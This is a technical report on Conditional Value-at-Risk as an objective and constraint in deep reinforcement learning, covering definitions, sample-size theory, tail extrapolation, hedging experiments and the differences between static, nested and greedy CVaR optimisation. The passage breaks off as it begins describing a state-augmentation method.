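# Conditional Value-at-Risk as an objective and constraint in deep reinforcement learning

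## What CVaR measures and how it enters reinforcement learning

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases. If a delivery robot makes a thousand trips and the chosen fraction is 5%, the CVaR is the mean result of the fifty worst trips. The measure comes from finance, where banks and insurers need to know how much money to hold against bad years. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) traces its spread into engineering design, energy planning and machine learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, normally aims for the best average result. CVaR is used when that average can hide bad outcomes that matter, as with a self-driving car whose few bad trips matter more than its many smooth ones.

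### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent acts in an environment, step by step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

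The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Safety problems often also track a cost return, which is the sum of safety costs such as collisions or broken speed limits. The bad outcomes are in the low tail of the return distribution and the high tail of the cost return distribution.

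The methods in the rest of this report build on policy gradients and critics. A policy gradient method runs some episodes and then shifts the policy network's weights so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. A critic is a separate network that predicts the future return (or cost) from a given state and action. It can learn by Monte Carlo, which waits for the episode to finish and compares the prediction with the actual return, or by bootstrapping, which uses the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state as the training target. Murphy notes that bootstrapping can diverge when the predictor is nonlinear, as neural networks are, while Monte Carlo avoids this problem but often learns much less efficiently.

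The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can yield a different return each time it runs. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean of the distribution of returns, while CVaR depends on the lower end of that distribution.

### Defining VaR and CVaR

Suppose a policy's return X is 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.08 and −50 with probability 0.02. Its mean is 9 + 0 − 1 = 8, which looks good.

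Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the quantile at which the worst α of outcomes begins:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

CVaR averages these quantiles over the whole of the tail:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to α

In the example, the quantile is −50 for every level u up to 0.02, then 0 up to 0.10, then 10. At α = 0.10, the tail holds 0.02 of probability at −50 and 0.08 at 0, so CVaR is (0.02 × −50 + 0.08 × 0)/0.10 = −10. At α = 0.05, the tail still holds 0.02 at −50 but only 0.03 at 0, so CVaR falls to −20. As α shrinks further, CVaR approaches the worst outcome, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

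Here α is always the tail fraction, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% of outcomes. Much of the literature writes 0.95 for the same tail. Royset, for example, works with costs and measures the level up from the lowest cost. Finance papers also tend to report the average loss as a positive number, so the −20 above would appear as an expected shortfall of 20.

The definition by quantiles is awkward to optimise, because the quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. For returns, the formula behind it reads

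CVaR_α(X) = max over y of { y − E[(y − X)⁺]/α }

where (z)⁺ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of y as a trial threshold. Raising it by a small amount gains that amount directly, and costs P(X ≤ y)/α times as much through the expected shortfall below it. The two balance when the probability at or below y reaches α, which is exactly where VaR sits.

With α = 0.05 in the example, y = −50 gives −50, y = 0 gives 0 − (0.02 × 50)/0.05 = −20, and y = 10 gives 10 − (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 60)/0.05 = −30. The maximum, −20, is the CVaR, and the y that attains it, 0, is the VaR. With α = 0.10, every y from 0 to 10 gives the maximum of −10, so the CVaR is −10 but the maximizing y is not unique.

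For a cost return C, where large is bad, the formula turns over:

CVaR_α(C) = min over y of { y + E[(C − y)⁺]/α }

Suppose the −50 in the example comes from a crash, and the designer also assigns each crash a safety cost of 50. The cost return is then 50 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, its VaR at α = 0.05 is 0, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20.

### When several outcomes tie at the quantile

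Many papers define CVaR more briefly, as the mean of X given that X is at or below VaR. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses it too, but first assumes a continuous return, which makes it correct. The definition gives the wrong answer in the example. VaR at α = 0.05 is 0, and the outcomes at or below 0 have total probability 0.10 and mean −10, but the true CVaR is −20. The shorter definition averages over the worst 10% of episodes instead of the worst 5%, because it includes every episode that returns exactly 0.

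| α | VaR | CVaR | Mean of X given X ≤ VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The agreement at α = 0.10 depends on how VaR is defined when the quantile is not unique. Some authors, including Luo and Delage, use the upper end of the interval. That end is 10 here, so the shortcut would return the plain mean of 8.

In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) correct for the excess probability P(X ≤ VaR) − α. They take the probability-weighted sum of outcomes at or below VaR, subtract VaR times this excess, and divide by α. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe the result as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. At α = 0.05, the weights are 0.6 on VaR and 0.4 on the crash, which gives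 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−50) = −20.

CVaR can be estimated correctly from sampled episodes by sorting their returns and averaging the lowest α share, even when some returns are tied. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) uses this procedure. Suppose α = 0.05 and 100 episodes produce 90 positive returns, 8 zeros and 2 crashes. The worst five episodes are the two crashes and three of the zeros, which average −20. Averaging every return at or below the VaR, which is zero here, would include ten episodes instead of five and give −10.

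Ties are common in reinforcement learning, since many tasks give a fixed reward for success and nothing for failure, and Greenberg and colleagues note that discrete rewards tend to produce them. Their training rule avoids the problem because it weights each episode by its distance below the quantile, which is zero for tied episodes. The error arises when someone computes a reported CVaR directly from the short definition. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this conditional mean never overstates the risk, so the error can only make a policy look safer than it is.

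### CVaR as an objective and as a constraint

Write G for the return and C for the cost return of a policy π. One use of CVaR makes it the thing to maximise:

maximise over π: CVaR_α(G)

The other keeps the mean as the goal and puts a ceiling d on the tail of the cost:

maximise over π: E[G], subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

A cautious policy that returns 5 every time and never crashes has a lower mean return than the example policy (5 against 8) but a higher CVaR at α = 0.05 (5 against −20). Maximising the mean therefore selects the example policy, while maximising CVaR at that α selects the cautious one. Whether the example policy satisfies the CVaR constraint depends on α as well as on d. With d = 15, it fails at α = 0.05, where its cost CVaR is 20, and passes at α = 0.10, where its cost CVaR is 10. A statement that an agent satisfies a CVaR limit therefore means little unless it gives the tail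 fraction α.

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula makes both problems approachable because it replaces a quantile with an expectation, which reinforcement learning methods can already estimate. Luo and Delage explain that once y is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary risk-neutral problem whose only reward is −(y − G)⁺, received at the end of the episode. The constraint is satisfied if any single y makes y + E[(C − y)⁺]/α at most d, because the true CVaR is the minimum of this expression over all y.

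Both formulas apply CVaR to the whole episode, evaluated from the start (static CVaR). Applying it again at every step (nested CVaR) is a different objective.

### Why not the mean, the variance or VaR?

When returns are averaged, good episodes can offset bad ones. Royset considers this reasonable when a decision repeats many times and only the long-run average matters, but much less reasonable for something that happens once or for a driverless car that has to perform well nearly every time.

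Variance measures spread but does not distinguish returns above the mean from returns below it. Reflecting the example around its mean gives a return of 6 with probability 0.90, 16 with probability 0.08 and 66 with probability 0.02. The mean is still 8 and the variance is still 76, but the worst outcome is now 6. A variance penalty is the same for both policies, whereas CVaR at α = 0.05 is −20 for the original and 6 for the reflected one.

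VaR is measured at the correct end of the distribution, but it gives only the point where the tail starts. Acerbi and Tasche describe it as the minimum loss in the worst cases, whereas most people would want the expected loss. If the crash in the example reduced the return by 5,000 instead of 50, VaR at α = 0.05 would remain at 0 while CVaR fell from −20 to −2,000. Royset describes a study that simulated 100,000 possible totals for earthquake damage around Vancouver over fifty years. The VaR at α = 0.10 was 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, which seems manageable for a large region, but the CVaR was 28.92 billion and the largest outcome was 373 billion.

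CVaR is also coherent, unlike VaR. A coherent risk measure meets four conditions: a position that can never lose has no positive risk; doubling a position doubles its risk; adding a sure gain lowers the risk by that amount; and the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates the last condition, called sub-additivity. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together, and the same arithmetic applies to hazards. Suppose two hazards each cause a loss of 100 in 3% of episodes, but never in the same episode. At α = 0.05, each hazard alone has a VaR of 0, but one or the other strikes in 6% of episodes, so the VaR of the total loss is 100. The CVaR is 60 for each hazard and 100 for the total, which is below the sum of 120. The conditional-mean shortcut also violates sub-additivity, giving 3 for each hazard and 100 for the pair.

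CVaR is also useful in finance because it preserves convexity. When the loss is a convex function of the decision, so is its CVaR, and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. This advantage is mostly lost in deep reinforcement learning, where the objective is already non-convex in the network's weights. The stronger reason to use CVaR there is that it depends on how bad the bad episodes are. A CVaR limit also implies a VaR limit. Since the VaR of a cost never exceeds its CVaR, a policy with CVaR_α(C) ≤ d exceeds d in at most a fraction α of episodes.

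### The worst mean over reweighted outcomes

CVaR has a second reading, in which the averaging over a tail disappears. Suppose outcome x_i has probability p_i, and an adversary may replace these probabilities with others, q_i, so long as none grows by more than a factor of 1/α. Then

CVaR_α(X) = min over q of Σ q_i x_i, with 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ q_i = 1

At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 20. It raises the probability of the crash from 0.02 to the limit of 0.40 and assigns the remaining 0.60 to the return of 0. The return of 10 then has zero probability, and the mean is −20. Royset explains the equivalence with two decision makers who always agree on a gamble's score. One trusts the probabilities and dislikes risk, while the other is indifferent to risk but suspects that the probabilities are wrong and guards against the worst error within the bound.

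This property is appealing for an agent trained in a simulator because it offers some protection if crashes are more frequent in reality than in training. But CVaR gives no protection against an accident that the simulator never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. The adversary also changes only the probabilities of outcomes, not their sizes, so if the designer set the penalty for a crash at 50 when it should have been 500, CVaR will be calculated from the wrong value.

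### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR does not depend on returns above the tail. If the example's usual return rises from 10 to 1,000, or falls to just above 0, CVaR at α = 0.05 stays at −20. An agent that maximises CVaR alone has no reason to prefer the higher usual return, which is an argument for the constrained form, where the mean still counts.

CVaR depends only on the average return within the tail. At the 5% level, a policy that returns −20 in each of its worst 5% of episodes has the same CVaR as one that returns −1,000 once in a thousand episodes and 0 in the rest of its tail. People who set a CVaR limit to prevent disasters may not consider these policies equally safe. The second is also harder to check, because a batch of a few hundred episodes will usually not include a −1,000 return.

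## Statistical theory: how many episodes a CVaR estimate needs

The simplest case is a fixed policy. It runs for n independent episodes, each producing a cost return C_i, and we estimate CVaR_α(C) from those n values without any network predictions. Even then, a small α can require tens of thousands of episodes. The same results hold for reward returns with the signs reversed.

### The empirical estimator

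The standard estimator replaces the expectation in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with a sample average:

estimated CVaR = min over y of { y + (1/(αn)) Σ (C_i − y)⁺ }

The CVaR estimate is the average cost of the worst α share of the n sampled episodes, with a fractional weight for the episode on the boundary if αn is not a whole number. With n = 400 and α = 0.01, it is the average of the four highest costs.

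For continuous costs with a finite variance and a positive density at VaR, the variance of the estimate in large samples is approximately

[ Var(C | C > VaR) + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)² ] / (αn)

The first term comes from the spread of costs within the tail, and the second comes from chance variation in how many episodes land there. The divisor is αn, whereas for the variance of an ordinary mean it is n. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 4.0, and 1,000 episodes give it a standard error of 0.20, against 0.03 for the mean. The CVaR estimate would need 39,000 episodes to match the standard error that the mean has with 1,000.

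The estimator is also biased towards making the policy look safer than it is. For any fixed y, the expression in braces is correct on average. But the estimator minimises over y separately in each sample, and an average of minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. The estimate therefore tends to fall below the true CVaR of a cost and above the true CVaR of a return. In the exponential example with 100 episodes, the average estimate is 3.90 instead of 4.00, which is a small bias compared with the standard error of 0.62.

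Kim and Hardy's *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* shows that a bootstrap, which estimates bias by resampling the observed data, can improve CVaR estimates. However, resampling cannot produce outcomes that are missing from the data.

### A rare catastrophe

Suppose an episode costs 1,000 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.01, catastrophes fill a fifth of the tail and harmless episodes fill the rest, so the true CVaR is 0.002 × 1,000/0.01 = 200. A batch of 400 episodes gives one of five answers:

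| Catastrophes in the batch | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 250 |
| 2 | 14% | 500 |
| 3 | 4% | 750 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 1,000 |

The estimates average 199.6, so the bias is negligible. But no single batch can yield an estimate of exactly 200, and nearly half yield an estimate of zero. The standard error is about 223, which is larger than the quantity being estimated.

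It takes roughly 1,500 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and 50,000 to reduce the standard error of the CVaR estimate to 20. The worst 1% of those 50,000 contains 500 episodes, but the estimate's precision depends on the catastrophes, which make up only about 100 of the 500. So the tail count αn can overstate how much information a sample gives about the tail.

### What the concentration bounds guarantee

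The variance formula is an approximation for large samples, but a concentration bound limits the size of the error at every n, except with some small probability δ.

Overestimates of a cost's CVaR are easier to bound than underestimates. The estimate is a minimum over y, so it cannot exceed the value of the expression when y is the true VaR. That value is an average of independent terms, so standard inequalities for averages apply. Underestimates matter more for a safety limit, but this argument doesn't cover them. The minimising y depends on the sample, so a proof has to control the error at every possible threshold at once. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) do this with a fine grid of thresholds in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

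Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that for bounded outcomes the probability of a given error falls exponentially with n. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a lower bound on CVaR that is always tighter than Brown's. Their upper bound, which a safety limit on cost needs, is tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments but not all. Unlike Brown's, it allows discrete outcomes, but its margin grows as 1/α when α shrinks, compared with 1/√α for Brown's.

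The upper bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the true distribution function can lie from the observed one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies no more than s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the observed one. The bound is therefore computed by moving probability s from the lowest observed costs to the maximum possible cost and taking the CVaR of the resulting distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives the same bound as a special case of a general method for bounding one variable's CVaR by another's.

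In the catastrophe example, with 400 harmless episodes and δ = 0.05, s is 0.061. This exceeds α, so the altered tail consists entirely of catastrophes and the upper bound is 1,000, which was already known. The bound stays at 1,000 until n exceeds about 15,000.

The upper bound depends on the maximum possible cost. The published paper stated that it did not, but Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected this to say that the bound does not depend on the *minimum*. No finite sample can rule out a cost that is rare enough and large enough, so an upper bound has to assume either a maximum cost or something about the tail.

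A better dependence on α is possible for bounded costs. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound on underestimation, for costs between 0 and 1, in which n appears only as αn. Rescaled to the catastrophe example, it requires about 26,000 episodes for 95% confidence that the estimate is no more than 100 below the true CVaR of 200. The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound would need about 1.5 million episodes for the same margin. The comparison is not quite fair, because the PAC-Bayesian formula contains the unknown true CVaR, which makes it more useful for planning an experiment than for reporting a result.

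### Costs without a maximum

When costs have no known maximum, the bounds for CVaR need an assumption about how fast large costs become rare. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, point out that bounds for VaR need no such assumption, since VaR does not depend on the size of the costs beyond it.

Their CVaR theorem covers only overestimates, and no cost distribution meets the assumptions of its main case as stated. That case concerns sub-Gaussian costs, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Such a cost exceeds its VaR with probability at most exp(−(VaR − mean)²/(2σ²)). The probability of exceeding VaR is α, so σ must be at least (VaR − mean)/√(2 ln(1/α)), but the theorem assumes a smaller σ.

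*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) bounds errors in both directions for light-tailed costs, those whose tail probabilities fall at least exponentially. For small ε, the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most a constant times exp(−c n α² ε²), where c depends on the distribution. The number of episodes n needed for this guarantee therefore grows as 1/(α²ε²), whereas the variance formula suggests 1/(αε²), which is 20 times less at α = 0.05. Much of that gap probably comes from the proof technique. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* conjectures that α can replace α² in similar bounds for unbounded costs.

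A heavy tail is a harder problem, and there the slow rate does not come from the proof. Suppose that only moments up to order 1 + λ are finite, with λ between 0 and 1, so that the variance may be infinite. Mulumudi and colleagues show that a truncated estimator, which caps extreme costs, has an error of order

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))

where M is an upper limit on the mean of C^(1+λ). They also prove that no learning method can beat this rate across all such distributions.

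A single rare event explains the exponent. If a catastrophe occurs in each episode with probability 1/n, about 37% of batches of n episodes will not contain one. The moment condition allows the loss from a catastrophe to be as large as (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). Multiplying that loss by 1/n and dividing by α gives its contribution to CVaR, which equals the error above.

Halving the error takes four times as many episodes when the variance is finite (λ = 1), eight times as many at λ = 0.5, and 64 times as many at λ = 0.2. Prashanth and colleagues obtain the same rate, but they assume a continuous cost distribution with no gaps, which excludes the catastrophe example and many tasks with fixed rewards. Mulumudi and colleagues do not need this assumption.

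Both groups truncate because one enormous cost, even divided by αn, can push the plain estimate far above the true CVaR. Truncation is awkward for a safety measure because it lowers the weight of the episodes that CVaR is meant to count. The designer also has to assume a value for M.

Heavy tails can also make the choice between options unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case with two options in which one truly has the lower CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse the empirical ranking. The probability of drawing such a sample falls no faster than about n^(−λ), up to logarithmic factors. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data makes these samples at most about ten times rarer. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that the instability is common.

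### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to use more than αn episodes. For many distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(C − u > x | C > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail; at ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. One can place u well below the VaR, fit ξ and σ to all the exceedances, and extrapolate to the worst α. If a share p of episodes exceeds u and s = p/α, then setting p times the probability above equal to α gives VaR = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1). Costs beyond VaR exceed it by (σ + ξ(VaR − u))/(1 − ξ) on average, and adding the two gives

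CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

for ξ below 1, above which the mean is infinite.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 episodes have costs above 50, with an average excess of 10, and that α = 0.001. The empirical estimate uses only the 10 worst episodes, while the Pareto fit uses all 500 with costs above 50. But the Pareto estimate depends heavily on ξ. If the average excess stays at 10, the CVaR is 99 for ξ = 0, 119 for ξ = 0.2 and 155 for ξ = 0.4.

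A lower threshold u leaves more exceedances to fit, but the Pareto approximation may not hold there yet. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) proves that the estimate converges to the true CVaR if the excesses above u follow the Pareto distribution exactly. If they do not, more episodes at the same threshold reduce the noise but leave a bias. The paper stresses that passing a goodness-of-fit test does not show that the model is exact.

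Their fitting method matches the mean and variance of the excesses. The variance is infinite when ξ is above 0.5, so the method needs ξ below 0.5, and their code restricts it to that range. The method therefore cannot represent the heavy tails for which the empirical estimator converges most slowly, and it tends to understate them.

Extrapolation also assumes that moderately bad episodes carry information about catastrophic ones. This is plausible for market losses of increasing size, but it fails if catastrophes have a separate cause. For example, if a robot's ordinary costs come from small delays and its rare large cost comes from a fall, a curve fitted to the delays gives no information about the fall.

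### Two hedging studies

Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on deep hedging, in which a neural network trades an asset to offset what the seller of an option will owe. An earlier version of the approach had to evaluate the objective separately for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a network. Their version computes the whole gradient by automatic differentiation, with the threshold held fixed.

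They first checked it on a two-parameter problem with a known optimum at (2, −1), using 2,000 simulated costs per step and α = 0.01. The Pareto version reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 steps, and the empirical version followed a similar path. The simulated costs were exactly generalised Pareto, so the test confirms that the optimisation works but gives little evidence of how it performs when the tail is misspecified.

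The hedging task uses an asset that starts at 100 and occasionally jumps upwards, an option that pays out above 140, and 63 daily trades. Two networks were identical except that one was trained on empirical CVaR and the other on Pareto-based CVaR, both at α = 0.001. Each was trained four times. During roughly the first 15 epochs, the Pareto version's validation CVaR fell faster and varied less. After about 20 epochs, their average validation CVaRs were similar.

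The researchers then measured hedging errors on 100,000 ordinary market paths and on 3,000 paths drawn only from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts:

| Hedging error | Ordinary, empirical | Ordinary, Pareto | Extreme, empirical | Extreme, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
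| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The gain on extreme paths is large, but it is not a 43% reduction in CVaR. The 3,000 paths are those with the largest payouts, which need not be those with the largest hedging errors. The mean over any 0.1% of scenarios is at most the CVaR at α = 0.001, so 17.49 and 10.03 are only lower bounds on the two policies' CVaRs and do not show which is lower. The validation figures suggest little difference in CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

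It is also unclear whether scarce data explains the gain. Repeated training runs used 50,000 to 400,000 paths, which puts 50 to 400 in the worst 0.1%. The Pareto version did better on extreme paths at every size, but neither version improved steadily with more data. If sampling error were the main problem, the empirical version should have improved with eight times as many paths.

In *EX-DRL*, Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024) instead put the Pareto tail inside a quantile critic. Their agent hedges a portfolio of client options over 30 days, paying 1% of the price of each option it trades. During training, a generalised Pareto distribution replaces the worst 5% of the critic's target distribution and supplies additional tail samples. They compared this agent with QR-D4PG, an otherwise similar agent, on 5,000 test scenarios.

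With annual volatility at 0.5 and CVaR at α = 0.01 as the objective, the 1% quantile of profit improved from −14.58 to −13.00 and the standard deviation fell from 3.50 to 2.65, but mean profit fell slightly, from −5.25 to −5.35. At α = 0.05, the mean improved and the 5% quantile rose from −10.66 to −9.68. The two agents performed about equally at low and medium volatility, and the advantage appeared mainly at high volatility.

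EX-DRL fits the Pareto distribution to the critic's own tail quantiles, not to observed returns, and then trains the critic on samples drawn from the fit, so these samples add no new evidence. The fit may smooth noisy quantiles, which would explain the better policies, but it cannot reveal a loss that is missing from the critic's estimates. The simulated stock price also has no jumps, so the experiment does not test the method on a separate, rare kind of catastrophe.

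### When the policy changes

The guarantees for the empirical estimator assume that the policy stays the same while the episodes accumulate. In training, each update changes the distribution of costs, so earlier episodes no longer describe the current policy. If an update raises the probability of the catastrophe from 0.002 to 0.003, only one episode in a thousand turns out differently, but the CVaR rises from 200 to 300.

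Training also selects policies by their CVaR estimates. If ten policies all have the original catastrophe distribution and each is tested on 400 episodes, the chance that at least one has an estimated CVaR of 0 is 99.7%, and choosing the lowest estimate would select such a policy. Mulumudi and colleagues bound the error of choosing the best option from a large class, but in their setting the choice doesn't affect the data distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy affects which episodes occur.

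A learned critic further weakens the link to sample size. Its predictions come from a network and, under bootstrapping, depend on its own earlier predictions, so a thousand predictions do not provide as much information as a thousand independent episodes.

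## Mathematical analysis: which CVaR an agent is optimising

More episodes reduce the error in a CVaR estimate but do not help an agent optimising the wrong quantity. Static and nested CVaR can have different optimal policies, and a common design for deep agents does not reliably optimise either. The examples below use exact probabilities, so the failures they show do not come from sampling or network prediction errors.

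### Static and nested CVaR

Suppose an episode consists of two fair coin tosses, each costing 0 or 1, and α = 0.5. The total cost is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The worst half of episodes contains all the episodes that cost 2 and half of those that cost 1, so the static CVaR is 1.5.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode:

nested CVaR = CVaR_α(C₁ + CVaR_α(C₂ + CVaR_α(C₃ + …)))

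Here C_t is the cost at step t, and each inner CVaR is conditional on what has happened so far. The CVaR of the second toss's cost is 1. Adding it to the first toss's cost gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the CVaR of that sum is 2. This is the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, although α is 0.5.

The gap widens as episodes get longer. With ten tosses, the static CVaR is 6.23 and the nested CVaR is 10, a total that occurs once in 1,024 episodes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that nested risk compounds the chance of a poor outcome at every step, which can make it much more conservative than static risk and harder to interpret.

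However, nested CVaR can also be too optimistic, as Lim and Malik point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an episode has a certain cost of 2 or a 10% chance of a cost of 10. At α = 0.5, both branches have a CVaR of 2, so the nested CVaR is 2. Over whole episodes, the cost is 10 with probability 0.05 and 2 with probability 0.5, which gives a static CVaR of (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 2)/0.5 = 2.8. An agent that keeps its nested CVaR below a limit of 2.5 can therefore still exceed that limit on static CVaR.

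### Time inconsistency

Standard reinforcement learning can break an episode into steps because the mean of the conditional means is the overall mean. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that CVaR lacks this property. Static CVaR is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start of an episode may no longer look best partway through.

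With probability 0.5, an agent receives 0 and stops. Otherwise it loses 10 and then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +6 or −4 with equal probability. With the sure option, the return is 0 or −10 with equal probability, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is −10. With the gamble, the worst half of episodes return −4 or −14 with equal probability, so the CVaR is −9 and the gamble is better when judged from the start.

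Once the agent has lost the 10, the CVaR of the gamble at α = 0.5 is −4 and that of the sure option is 0. An agent that recalculates CVaR at this point counts only the worst half of the remaining outcomes, so it refuses the gamble. Static CVaR prefers the gamble because the losing branch is exactly the worst half of all episodes. It therefore averages over every outcome in that branch, where the gamble pays +1 on average.

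Samuelson and Yang describe two ways to deal with this. The agent can commit to the initial plan and never revise it, or the designer can choose a risk measure that is consistent over time. Nested CVaR is one such measure. An agent optimising it rejects the gamble both at the start (−14 against −10) and after the loss, but this consistency makes its static CVaR worse.

Time inconsistency affects constraints too. Suppose the designer treats the losses as a safety cost and limits its static CVaR to 9.5. The gamble satisfies this limit at the start. In the losing branch, the CVaR of the total cost is 14 with the gamble and 10 with the sure option, so neither action meets the limit. A static CVaR limit on the whole episode does not bound the risk that remains in a branch that has already gone badly.

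An agent optimising static CVaR can also incur needless costs in branches outside the tail. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott construct an example with α = 0.5 in which half of the episodes incur an unavoidable discounted cost of 0.4. In the other half, the agent can either incur a discounted cost of 0.2 for no benefit or incur no cost. Both policies have a CVaR of 0.4, so both are optimal at the start. Rigter breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the best mean among those with the best CVaR.

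### Acting greedily on a critic's CVaR

Many deep agents use a critic, such as an implicit quantile network, that predicts the distribution of future returns, and take the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR. This needs only a small change to existing code, because the agent compares actions by CVaR instead of the mean. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, attribute the method's wide use to this simplicity and list examples for both online learning and learning from fixed datasets.

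Lim and Malik prove that greedy agents in general optimise neither static nor nested CVaR. In the example above, the greedy agent refuses the gamble, as an agent optimising nested CVaR would, and gets a static CVaR of −10 instead of −9. The proof uses two other small problems, shown here with α = 0.2 and specific numbers.

In the first problem, the agent chooses at the start between a sure return of 0.05 and a risky route. The route returns 0 if two separate mishaps both occur, each with probability 0.3, and 1 otherwise. It fails in 9% of episodes, so its static CVaR is 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. The greedy agent and an agent that optimises static CVaR both take the route. But each mishap is more likely than α, so the nested calculation counts only the case where the mishap occurs at each step. This gives the route a value of 0, so an agent that optimises nested CVaR takes the sure 0.05.

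In the second problem, the agent makes its choice after the first mishap. The risky action now fails with probability 0.3, so its CVaR at that point is 0 and the greedy agent takes the sure 0.05. From the start, the greedy policy returns 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.05. A policy that takes the risky action has a CVaR of 0.55 from the start.

In both problems, the critic correctly predicts the return distribution of the agent's policy, and the error comes from using the same α at every state. In the second problem, the worst 20% of episodes fall within the 30% that suffer the first mishap. After that mishap, the agent should choose actions based on the worst two-thirds of possible outcomes, but it uses only the worst fifth.

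The loss can be large. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with two decisions and α = 0.1. At each decision, the agent can accept a sure −5 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Taking both gambles has a CVaR of (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. (The paper prints 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1.) The greedy agent would take the sure −5 at the second decision. Given that, the total return has a CVaR of −15 if it gambles first and −10 if it takes the sure option first, so it takes the sure option twice and ends with −10.

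In all these examples, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for static CVaR. Adding memory to the network would not help if the agent still chose actions greedily. The examples prove that greedy selection has no general guarantee, but they don't show how often it fails in practice.

Zhou and colleagues propose learning the distribution of the whole episode's return, conditional on the full history. This removes the bias, but the number of histories grows quickly with episode length. For CVaR, the current state and one extra number can replace the full history.

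### Adding accumulated reward to the state

Bäuerle and Ott start from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, y − E[(y − G)⁺]/α maximised over y. Their method, restated for returns, has three steps:

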